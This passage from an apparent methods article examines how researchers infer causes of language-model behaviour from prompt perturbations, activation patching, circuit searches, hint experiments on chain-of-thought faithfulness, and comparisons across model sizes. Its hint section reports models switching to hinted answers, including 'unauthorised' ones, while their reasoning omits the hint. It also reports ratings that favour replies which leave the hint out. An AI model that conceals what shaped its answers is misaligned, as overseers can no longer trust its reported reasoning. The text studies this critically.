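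DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. These drops are smaller than the averages for the nine larger models, though about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer. A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, so the reasoning alone would not reveal the mechanism.

### Two models with the same scores

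Even with a flawless edit, a changed answer would show only that the model is not an ideal solver, not that it relies on memory. The same is true of the renamed mathematics problems.

A model that ignores the figures could answer 24% of the questions from remembered facts and guess the rest, getting half of those right, for a score of 24 + 38 = 62%. With symbols, it might recognise the topic of only 8% of the questions, and its score would fall to 8 + 46 = 54%. A second model, with no remembered facts, could also score 62% by working out 24% of the answers from the figures and guessing the rest. With symbols, it might often lose track of which placeholder stands for which variable, work out only 8%, and also score 54%. If the two models succeed on the same questions, even their individual answers could match.

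A different perturbation could distinguish these two. If the figures in a question imply that smoking protects against cancer, the model relying on remembered facts will give the familiar answer, and the other will give the answer the figures imply. The result would rule out one explanation but leave others, including a mixture of the two.

People's reasoning also varies with content. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) describes research in which people accepted logically invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They relied heavily on belief in that task, but this does not show that they could not follow an argument at all.

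The Caliper results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. When these models must answer immediately, replacing the variable names in CLadder's interventional questions with symbols lowers their accuracy by about 7 points on average. Losing the familiar meanings probably causes part of this drop, and garbled questions may cause another part of unknown size. The experiment does not show that the models lack a procedure for causal reasoning, or that remembered facts produced their correct answers.

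### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can study mechanism by intervening inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use as input. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two texts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. This comes close to measuring the mechanism estimand defined at the start, which is the effect of changing only an internal state.

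Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used it to study a problem much like Caliper's, namely whether a model handles letters and familiar words in the same way. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, unfinished syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, and the tempting wrong one is B. Their measure is

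$$\delta = \text{logit}(C) - \text{logit}(B),$$

where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. A positive $\delta$ means that the model prefers C.

The experiment takes three runs. The clean run uses the original syllogism. The corrupted run changes the second B to an unrelated letter, say D, so the premises no longer connect and C no longer follows. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted text again, but the researchers replace the output of one component with its output from the clean run. Suppose $\delta$ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The replacement has then restored half of the difference:

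$$\frac{0.5-(-1)}{2-(-1)} = 0.5.$$

Repeating this for every component shows which ones can restore the correct answer. In GPT-2 Medium, one of the most important was an attention head in layer 11. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. At first the model leans towards B, because the first premise contains "All A are B". Other heads detect that B appears twice, the head in layer 11 lowers B's score, and later heads copy C to the end of the text. Kim and colleagues call this set of heads a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular task.

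They then tested the circuit by replacing heads' outputs with averages, which removes the information specific to each syllogism. Disabling the circuit's heads lowered performance, so the circuit was necessary. Disabling all the other heads left performance intact, so it was also sufficient. The same circuit was necessary for syllogisms with familiar words, but it was sufficient only for those with true premises, such as men being human and humans mortal, and not those with false premises, such as people being blond.

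Changing the subject of the syllogism, which should not matter, had no average effect on $\delta$ with letters but lowered it by 0.66 with familiar words. That loss was about three times the original margin, though it varied widely between syllogisms. So a model whose answers depend heavily on familiar words still used some of the same machinery for letters and words, which scores alone could not have shown. A drop like Caliper's therefore need not mean that a model has no general procedure. However, GPT-2 Medium completed only 67% of these syllogisms correctly, and nobody has traced this circuit in the models tested on CLadder.

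Patching results also have limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an intervention supports a claim about its effect on the output for the tested prompts. It does not show that the researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the effect holds for other prompts. Being able to read information from the activations is even weaker evidence, because the model may not use that information.

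### Different circuits from the same model

A component's measured effect depends on the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that a typical effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. Exact calculations are too slow for large models, so researchers often use approximations. The approximate estimates frequently varied by more than their average.

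To see how this affects circuits, they drew 100 new samples from the same data for each of three tasks and three models and searched for a circuit each time. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.561. Changing the search settings could make the circuits differ far more. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, two searches for the circuit that compares years found 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet each circuit reproduced the full model's answers on about 80% of prompts.

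Another pair of circuits, for identifying the indirect object of a sentence, overlapped by only 0.071. Both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained much of the model's behavior. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard caution that unstable circuits do not prove that several mechanisms fit equally well, because more data or better approximations might reduce the variation. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

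An earlier experiment avoided sampling error by using a network small enough to list every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained the network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical operations.

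They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. XOR has several equivalent formulas. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another checks for either of the two mixed cases. Both of the algorithms they tested matched the network's response to interventions perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto it. These explanations agreed on everything the criteria measured, so more data would not have helped choose between them, and the mechanism was not identified in the causal inference sense.

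Widening the network's hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, so the extra demands on a large language model might also rule some explanations out, but nobody can list all the circuits in such a model to check. Researchers also choose what form the explanation takes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that earlier researchers described some networks as machines moving between a fixed set of states, without any circuits.

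If two circuits both predict how the model responds to a change, an engineer who only wants to control the output can use either. But predicting the response is not enough to show that the model reasons rather than remembers, because some of the explanations that predict it may involve reasoning and others may not.

### Correct outputs by the wrong route

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a process that the model never uses on ordinary text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. An intervention could activate these pathways, but the test prompts alone never did, so the models' normal answers were unchanged. Turning the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them.

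One task asks the model to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used an optimisation method to search the activations for a direction that controls the answer. With three of the four kinds of hidden pathway, 81 to 100% of the method's successes on this task came mainly from the planted pathway. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%. The search selected whatever changed the answer, whether or not it was part of the model's own mechanism.

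These pathways were artificial, so the high percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. To investigate that, Liu and Chen held later neurons within their ranges on normal prompts and checked how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on unusual neuron activity, and none of the successes from plain activation patching did. The exception was a search that could not use the most obvious directions in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the search's 154 successes on the verb task (32%) looked suspicious in one version of the test.

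This is encouraging for plain patching, but the check can miss nearly all wrong-route successes of one kind. On models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) will test whether internal signals can at least predict which of a model's correct answers are fragile. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that read the activations was right 58.37% of the time, and one based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69.23% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The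 organisers decide which solutions count as robust from the model's answers to the altered problems, so even a perfect entry would predict behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it.

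## Inserting a hint and reading the model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading that text is far easier than tracing activations. Hint experiments test whether what influenced the answer appears in that text. A researcher asks the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option, then checks whether the answer changes to the hinted option and whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

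Chua and Evans (2025) give an example in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, where a model is asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly answers Mississippian. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours the other option, Hohokam, the model switches to it. In one reply, the model reasons that Mississippian fits better but defers to the professor. In another, it simply asserts that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders. Researchers call the second kind of reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

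The design comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These included a suggested answer, or solved examples whose correct options followed a pattern. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

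*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, the code of a grading program, and an answer taken without authorisation. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

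### Replications and the choice of judge

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions from the same two benchmarks, always hinting at a wrong option. The five hints that consist of added text produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Chua and Evans had measured 59% for the same model with the professor hint. Young's hints were more explicit than the originals, and the hosted model may have changed, but the choice of judge also affects the measured rate.

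In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared the Sonnet judge with a search for telltale phrases, backed by a panel of three AI judges for the unclear cases:

| Hint | Switched answers | Share of hinted runs (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel (%) | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 34 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 11 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
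| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 26 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Answer the grading program expects | 2,829 | 47 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Answer taken without authorisation | 3,232 | 54 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The phrase search counted any reference to the professor, while the Sonnet judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The judge's stricter question is closer to what researchers want to know, but answering it requires an AI to infer a cause from a text, and Young did not check either method against human labels. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports that a similar judge found only 31% of the acknowledgements that people had marked, and that only 36% of the ones it identified were real.

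*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for two small recent models, 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B. The hints were casual remarks by the user, such as a stated preference for one of the options.

The effect on answers also appears in newer and larger models. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time when the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for it and 49% when the sentence only asserted that it was correct, both far above the rate without a hint. The assertion's effect depended on its source, moving GPT-5.4's answers by 71 points when it came from an authority and by 4 when it came from the patient.

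### What a switched answer shows

Three claims can follow from such an experiment. The first is that the hint raised the share of hinted answers on average. The second is that the hint caused one particular answer. The third is that the written reasoning for that answer left out a real cause, which can be true only if the hint caused the answer.

Suppose that a model answers ten items, and that on each of them it has a 20% chance of choosing the hinted wrong option without the hint and a 50% chance with it. One run of each version gives, in a typical case:

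| | Hinted option, with hint | Another option, with hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Hinted option, without hint** | 1 | 1 |
| **Another option, without hint** | 4 | 4 |

The model chooses the hinted option on 2 of the 10 items without the hint and on 5 with it. Ten items are too few to establish an average effect of 30 points, but hundreds of repeated runs would confirm it. Four answers switched to the hinted option, but 1.6 on average (10 × 0.8 × 0.2) would also switch to it between two runs *without* a hint. The hint therefore accounts for roughly 2.4 of the four switches, and the data do not show which ones.

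More runs would not show whether the hint caused one sampled answer, because each run is a new random draw. A researcher would have to see what that same run would have produced without the hint, which is Holland's fundamental problem. If the hint never pushes the model away from the hinted option, it caused $(0.5-0.2)/0.5 = 60\%$ of the hinted answers. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Neither calculation identifies which of the hinted answers the hint caused.

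This problem would not arise if a model always gave the same answer to the same text. Chen and colleagues and Young both set the temperature to zero, but hosted models still vary a little at that setting. Even without that variation, a baseline perturbation, such as a remark about the professor that favours no option, would be needed to show whether adding any sentence at all would have changed the answer. Chua and Evans found that random variation and sensitivity to wording changed answers about 1% to 5% of the time, while the hints changed their reasoning models' answers roughly 10% to 30% of the time.

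Experimental design can make an answer less likely to match the hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly, and asks open-ended questions, where a random error is unlikely to coincide with the hint. A match is therefore strong evidence that the hint influenced that particular answer.

### Rates calculated from switched answers

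The usual mention rate is the number of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint, divided by all switched answers. Some of those switches happened by chance, and reasoning that omits a hint with no influence has omitted nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore scaled the rate. Luo and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{score} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{switched answers that mention the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}},\; 1\right\},$$

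where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for chance switches. If $\alpha$ is the share of switches due to the hint, it is 0.6 in the ten-item example. One mention among the four switches would then give a score of 42% instead of 25%. Reading this as the mention rate for genuinely influenced answers assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint when the switch is due to chance. If mentions are equally common in both kinds of switch, the correct figure is still 25%.

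Young makes no such correction, which matters most for hints that seldom work. If 1% of all hinted runs switched to the hinted option by chance, the same scaling would raise the Sonnet judge's figure from 35.5% to 39% for the supposed earlier answer, and from 79.4% to 81% for the unauthorised one. If 5% switched by chance, the figures would be 66% and 87%. So chance could account for up to about half the gap between these two hints, though probably less.

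Looking only at switched answers creates another problem, because what a model writes about the hint may affect whether it follows the hint. Suppose two models each mention the hint in 60 of 100 runs and switch their answers in 30 of the other 40. When the first model mentions the hint, it usually goes on to reject it, and switches in only 10 of those 60 runs. The second switches in 50. Among switched answers, the first model's mention rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the second's is 50 out of 80, or 63%. The second looks far more open, even though both models mention the hint equally often and switch without mentioning it equally often.

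Luo and colleagues propose a method that shows how much selection can change the score. It deletes from the question anything that the model's explanation did not credit, including an unmentioned hint, and asks the model again. This removes silent switches from the calculation, so the score is 100% by construction. The method is a sensible way to stop a hint from affecting the answer, but it doesn't make the model more likely to mention one. Selection may also partly explain why, in their experiments, an instruction to ignore the user's opinion lowered the scores to 1.9% for Qwen and zero for Gemma. The instruction may have mainly prevented the switches in which the model openly deferred to the user.

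Reporting mentions for all runs is therefore useful too. Linzmayer and Elhadad did so for 1,153 of their questions and found the false sentence mentioned in 81% to 98% of reasoning traces. Chua and Evans also calculated precision, which is how often a model had actually switched its answer when it acknowledged an influence. Reasoning models still did better than the others on a measure that combined precision with the mention rate.

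### From hint to reasoning to answer

The written reasoning comes between the hint and the answer, so it is an intermediate variable:

$$\text{hint} \longrightarrow \text{written reasoning} \longrightarrow \text{answer}$$

A second arrow may run directly from the hint to the answer, since the model can still use the prompt when it chooses an option. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a shortcut. Checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint does not reveal which route the effect took. The reasoning may favour facts that support the professor's option without ever mentioning the professor. It may also quote the professor but have no effect on the answer.

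To separate the routes, a researcher has to control the reasoning, just as with the retrieved documents in the earlier example. Let $Y(h,c)$ be the chance of the hinted answer when the prompt is version $h$ and the reasoning is what the model wrote for version $c$, with 0 for no hint and 1 for the hint. The two effects are

$$\text{direct} = Y(1,0)-Y(0,0), \qquad \text{indirect} = Y(0,1)-Y(0,0).$$

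For the indirect effect, the researcher copies the reasoning from a hinted run into a prompt without the hint and lets the model answer. If the hinted option then comes up 40% of the time, against 20% without any hint in the ten-item example, the reasoning carries 20 points of the effect. (The two effects need not add up to the total, because the hint may work differently depending on the reasoning that accompanies it.)

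Zaman and Srivastava made these swaps using reasoning that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, they found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer key in the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the hinted option.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. They ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 100 times per question with and without a professor's hint, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. After each sentence of it, they pasted the reasoning up to that point into a prompt without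 the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as the pasted part grew longer, with no single decisive sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small steps.

The repeated runs establish the hint's average effect on each question, but not whether the hint caused the answer in the chosen run. If a hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer from 20% to 30%, as many as two-thirds of the runs that gave that answer could have given it without the hint. Selecting runs by their answer is also a problem, because reasoning that ends in option B will tend to make B more likely as the model receives more of it, whether a hint or chance led to B. Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effects may have the same weakness, since they appear to come from items whose answers had switched.

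A suitable control would be reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the transplant on 40 medical cases but note that they lacked this control. In their data, the hinted answer reached a 50% chance about a third of the way through the reasoning when the hint gave invented evidence, but almost three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The later rise could partly reflect how late the model normally settles on an answer. A researcher could estimate the average indirect effect by transplanting reasoning from randomly chosen hinted and unhinted runs, whatever answer they reached. Across all their runs, not only those selected by answer, Macar and colleagues found that the word "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, was 30% less common with the hint, so the hint did alter the reasoning.

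Researchers can also write the hint into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does this while keeping the user's question identical, which tests the arrow from reasoning to answer. It does not show that a hint in the prompt works by the same route. (Lanham and colleagues' experiments with truncated reasoning belong with the comparison of model sizes.)

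### Omission and concealment

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete. A short text cannot list everything that affected a computation spread across a large network, and it may describe some influences correctly while leaving out the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* likewise treats completeness as separate from whether the reasoning affects the answer.

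To support their argument, Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several switched replies would mention the hint. For the small Gemma 3 model with the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 replies. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of replies would also reach 90%, because $1-0.87^{16} \approx 0.9$. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but not why the other replies omit it. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra replies made little difference in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that some replies that omit the hint are incomplete and others are unfaithful, but extra replies would also make little difference if the models mentioned the hint very rarely.

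Brevity probably explains much of why final responses mention the hint less often than the reasoning does. Using keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final responses, which he describes as suppression. Final responses normally leave out most of the reasoning, so the gap alone is weak evidence of deliberate omission. A useful comparison would be how often final responses repeat other facts from the reasoning that were equally important to the answer.

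Brevity is a less convincing explanation for omissions in the reasoning itself. When Chua and Evans told models without special reasoning training to include all relevant factors, the models did not mention the hint significantly more often. Chua and Evans also had GPT-4o compare pairs of replies that gave the same answer. It rated the reply that did not acknowledge the hint higher in 63% to 71% of the pairs with a clear winner, so a model trained on such ratings could learn to leave hints out as a matter of style. A mention rate therefore does not show that a model is concealing the hint, which would require evidence about why the text omits it.

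## Comparing perturbation effects across model sizes and providers

In Young's hint experiment, the 12 models differed widely in how often they acknowledged a hint, and model size accounted for only 7% of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, but their rates differed by almost 25 percentage points.

Neither a weak nor a strong relation between model size and sensitivity to a perturbation shows whether size affects sensitivity, because experimenters control the edit to a prompt but not how the models differ. Models of different sizes usually also differ in training data and training methods. Hosted models can differ in their system prompts (standing instructions that users don't see), in decoding settings such as temperature, and in safety layers that block or replace some replies. Any of these differences could hide an effect of size or be mistaken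 for one.

The interaction $\Delta(m_1,s)-\Delta(m_2,s)$ still describes how the perturbation effect differs between two named models. Saying that larger models are less sensitive makes a further causal claim, about size, which pairing originals with variants does not support.

### Total and direct effects in a two-number problem

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, ran into this problem early, when they compared 13 language models on short arithmetic problems. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more. The numbers $N$ and the operation (here addition) determine the correct result $G$, which is 25. The model gives an answer $R$. New numbers can affect the answer by two routes:

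$$N \to G \to R \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \to R.$$

If 12 and 13 become 5 and 9, the correct result changes to 14, and the model's answer should change with it. If they instead become 20 and 5, the correct result is still 25, so a change in the model's answer can only come from the second route.

Let $r(a,b)$ be the model's most likely answer when the numbers are $a$ and $b$. With replacement numbers $a'$ and $b'$ drawn at random, the two effects for this problem are

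$$\text{total} = \Pr\bigl[r(a',b') \neq r(12,13) \,\big|\, a'+b' \neq 25\bigr],$$

$$\text{direct} = \Pr\bigl[r(a',b') \neq r(12,13) \,\big|\, a'+b' = 25\bigr].$$

A perfect solver has a total effect of 100% and a direct effect of zero. A model that always answers 10 scores zero on both, and a model that repeats the first number scores close to 100% on both. The gap between the two effects is therefore more informative than either alone. Even a gap of 100 points doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model whose answers are always one too high would have the same gap.

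Stolfo and colleagues treated wording the same way. To measure its direct effect, they replaced a story about 6 cases of 17 T-shirts with one about 17 friends who each need 6 roller coaster tickets, which requires the same multiplication. To measure its total effect, they used a new story that required a different operation.

Their second measure averages the relative changes in the probabilities that the model assigns to the old and new correct results. Suppose the numbers in a problem change to 5 and 9, and the model's probability for 25, the old result, falls from 60% to 1%, while its probability for 14, the new result, rises from 1% to 50%. The relative changes are $(0.60-0.01)/0.01 = 59$ and $(0.50-0.01)/0.01 = 49$, which average 54. If the two small probabilities had been 0.1% instead of 1%, the average would have been 549, although the model's answers would have been the same.

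GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, looks far more robust than GPT-J, which has 6 billion, on the probability measure, but the share of changed answers shows little sign of robustness in either model. On the probability measure, the total effect of the numbers was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX. However, both models changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed.

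### Size and instruction tuning

The biggest improvement in the study came with OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci models, which have 175 billion parameters. On two-number problems, Davinci-003 changed its answer 17% of the time when the correct result stayed the same and almost always when the result changed. However, every 175-billion-parameter model in the study was instruction-tuned, while the nine GPT-2 and EleutherAI models were not and had at most 20 billion parameters. The improvement could come from size, instruction tuning, some other part of OpenAI's training, or a combination of these. Separating them would require at least a model of the same size without instruction tuning.

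The models also differed in how accessible they were. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so Stolfo and colleagues had to approximate the probability measure for GPT-3. When measuring direct effects, they excluded cases where the correct result was not among those tokens.

A further comparison used LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, to try to separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning. The models had 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and none were instruction-tuned. The gap between total and direct effects grew with size. This is better evidence about size than the original comparison, because the models share a developer and a similar design. But the smallest LLaMA had a gap of 9.0 points, while GPT-NeoX, with nearly three times as many parameters, had a gap of only 5.2. Differences between families can evidently outweigh a large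 difference in size.

To test tuning, they compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Alpaca, a version that Stanford researchers had tuned on instructions. The gap rose only from 9.0 to 9.5 points. Both effects fell, so Alpaca was less disturbed by irrelevant changes but also less responsive to relevant ones. Alpaca's instructions covered tasks like writing emails and social media posts, while OpenAI's tuning used other material and, for Davinci-003, reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that one kind of tuning did little to widen the gap in one small model, but not what OpenAI's tuning did for a model 25 times as large.

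The Davinci advantage also depended on how many numbers the problems contained. With three numbers instead of two, Davinci-003 changed its answer 87% of the time when the correct result had not changed. A researcher who tested only three-number problems would have found a much smaller improvement.

### Synonyms and grammar in 23 models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They used 15,858 questions from MMLU, 1,000 from SQuAD and the 135 open questions of AMEGA. SQuAD answers are phrases in Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA scores clinical advice against medical guidelines. For one set of variants, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a parser found sentences that allowed a grammatical change, such as from active to passive, and the Llama model rewrote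 them.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average, and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.6. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, where synonyms lowered a word-overlap score by 3.4 points and grammatical changes lowered it by 2.7. On AMEGA, which awards up to 50 points per case, the average losses were 1.3 points for synonyms and 0.5 for grammatical changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar.

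The two edits also differ in how much text they change and how much information they remove. In the study's MMLU example, the synonym version rewrites the question and all four answer options, turning the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", into "Ladder of necessities". The grammatical version leaves the options unchanged. Students learn Abraham Maslow's theory under its usual name, so the synonyms remove information that a person would also use. The prompt had asked the Llama model to preserve technical terms, but it didn't do so here.

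Kostić and colleagues also examined whether the edits changed the ranking of the models. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The 23 models form 253 pairs. With synonyms, τ was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA, so roughly 3, 9 and 14 pairs swapped. With grammatical changes, it was 0.99 on MMLU and 0.87 on both SQuAD and AMEGA.

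Some of these swaps involve models that were practically tied. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD after the synonym edit. Those ranks match the study's similarity score, which gives credit for answers close in meaning. By that score, the models in 8th to 12th place were within half a point of each other on the original questions. Randomly resampling the original questions, without editing them, would show how many swaps to expect by chance.

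The effect of size seemed to depend on the task. When words were replaced with synonyms, larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of size and the drop) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). The researchers conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust. This is a fair reading of their scores, but the MMLU result depends heavily on measuring losses in percentage points.

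### Points, log-odds and margins over guessing

Suppose an edit lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 90% and another's from 60% to 50%. The first model lost 5 points and the second lost 10. But the first model's odds of a correct answer fell from 19 to 9, and the second's from 1.5 to 1. In log-odds, the scale behind Długosz and colleagues' odds ratios, the losses are

$$\ln 19 - \ln 9 \approx 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 1.5 - \ln 1 \approx 0.41,$$

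so the first model now has the larger loss. Counting errors gives the same order, since the first model's errors doubled while the second's rose by a quarter.

The same reversal occurs in the MMLU results. The table shows results for two model families under the synonym edit. The last column gives the drop in accuracy divided by the model's original accuracy above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

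| Model | Original (%) | Synonyms (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (log-odds) | Share of margin lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 51.5 | 5.7 | 0.23 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 62.5 | 8.7 | 0.39 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 67.0 | 9.5 | 0.47 | 18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 56.3 | 9.7 | 0.41 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 68.8 | 8.4 | 0.43 | 16 |
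| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 76.1 | 9.4 | 0.62 | 16 |

The larger Gemma models lost more in both points and log-odds, but each of the four lost just under a fifth of its margin. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the loss shrank slightly in points, grew by half in log-odds and fell by a third as a share of the margin. Caliper's results by size similarly depended on whether losses were measured in points or relative to the margin.

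Floor effects like those in Caliper also add to the MMLU correlation, since the smallest Gemma model got only 13.3% of the original questions right and a 1-billion-parameter Llama got 25.7%.

The right scale depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how many extra mistakes an edit will cause per hundred questions should use percentage points. A researcher who claims that larger models hold their knowledge in a more fragile form needs to explain how lost knowledge lowers accuracy. For example, if an edit makes every model forget the same share of what it knew and guess instead, every model will lose the same share of its margin above chance, but the models that knew most will lose the most percentage points.

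Some comparisons don't depend on this choice. If one model's accuracy falls and another's rises, no scale that keeps scores in order can reverse the result. Models that start at the same accuracy are also easy to compare. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-4.1-Nano, answered 69.6% and 69.9% of the original MMLU questions correctly, and their accuracy fell by 10.2 and 7.8 points when synonyms were substituted. GPT-5-Nano lost more on all three scales, and with over 15,000 questions, chance is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show which of the many differences between the two models is responsible.

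### A size trend in written reasoning

A well-known claim about model size concerns how much models rely on the reasoning they write out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) first tested one 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. If the answer already matched the one given after the full reasoning, the later sentences had probably not influenced it. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Ranking all eight question sets by how much the reasoning affected the answer gave nearly the same order when another model inserted a mistake into the reasoning.

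To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. They interpret a high share as a sign that the model reached its answer independently of the reasoning, which would make that reasoning less likely to be faithful. They applied the measure to a series of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of questions. On seven of the sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model. On six, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models. Lanham and colleagues suggest that only models of a certain ability, and no higher, produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

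However, a model can give the same answer twice for very different reasons. It may know the answer already, or it may pick option A whatever the question says. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, adjusted for this habit. Without any written reasoning, they asked each question again with its options in a random order and recorded how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided the original measure by this rate:

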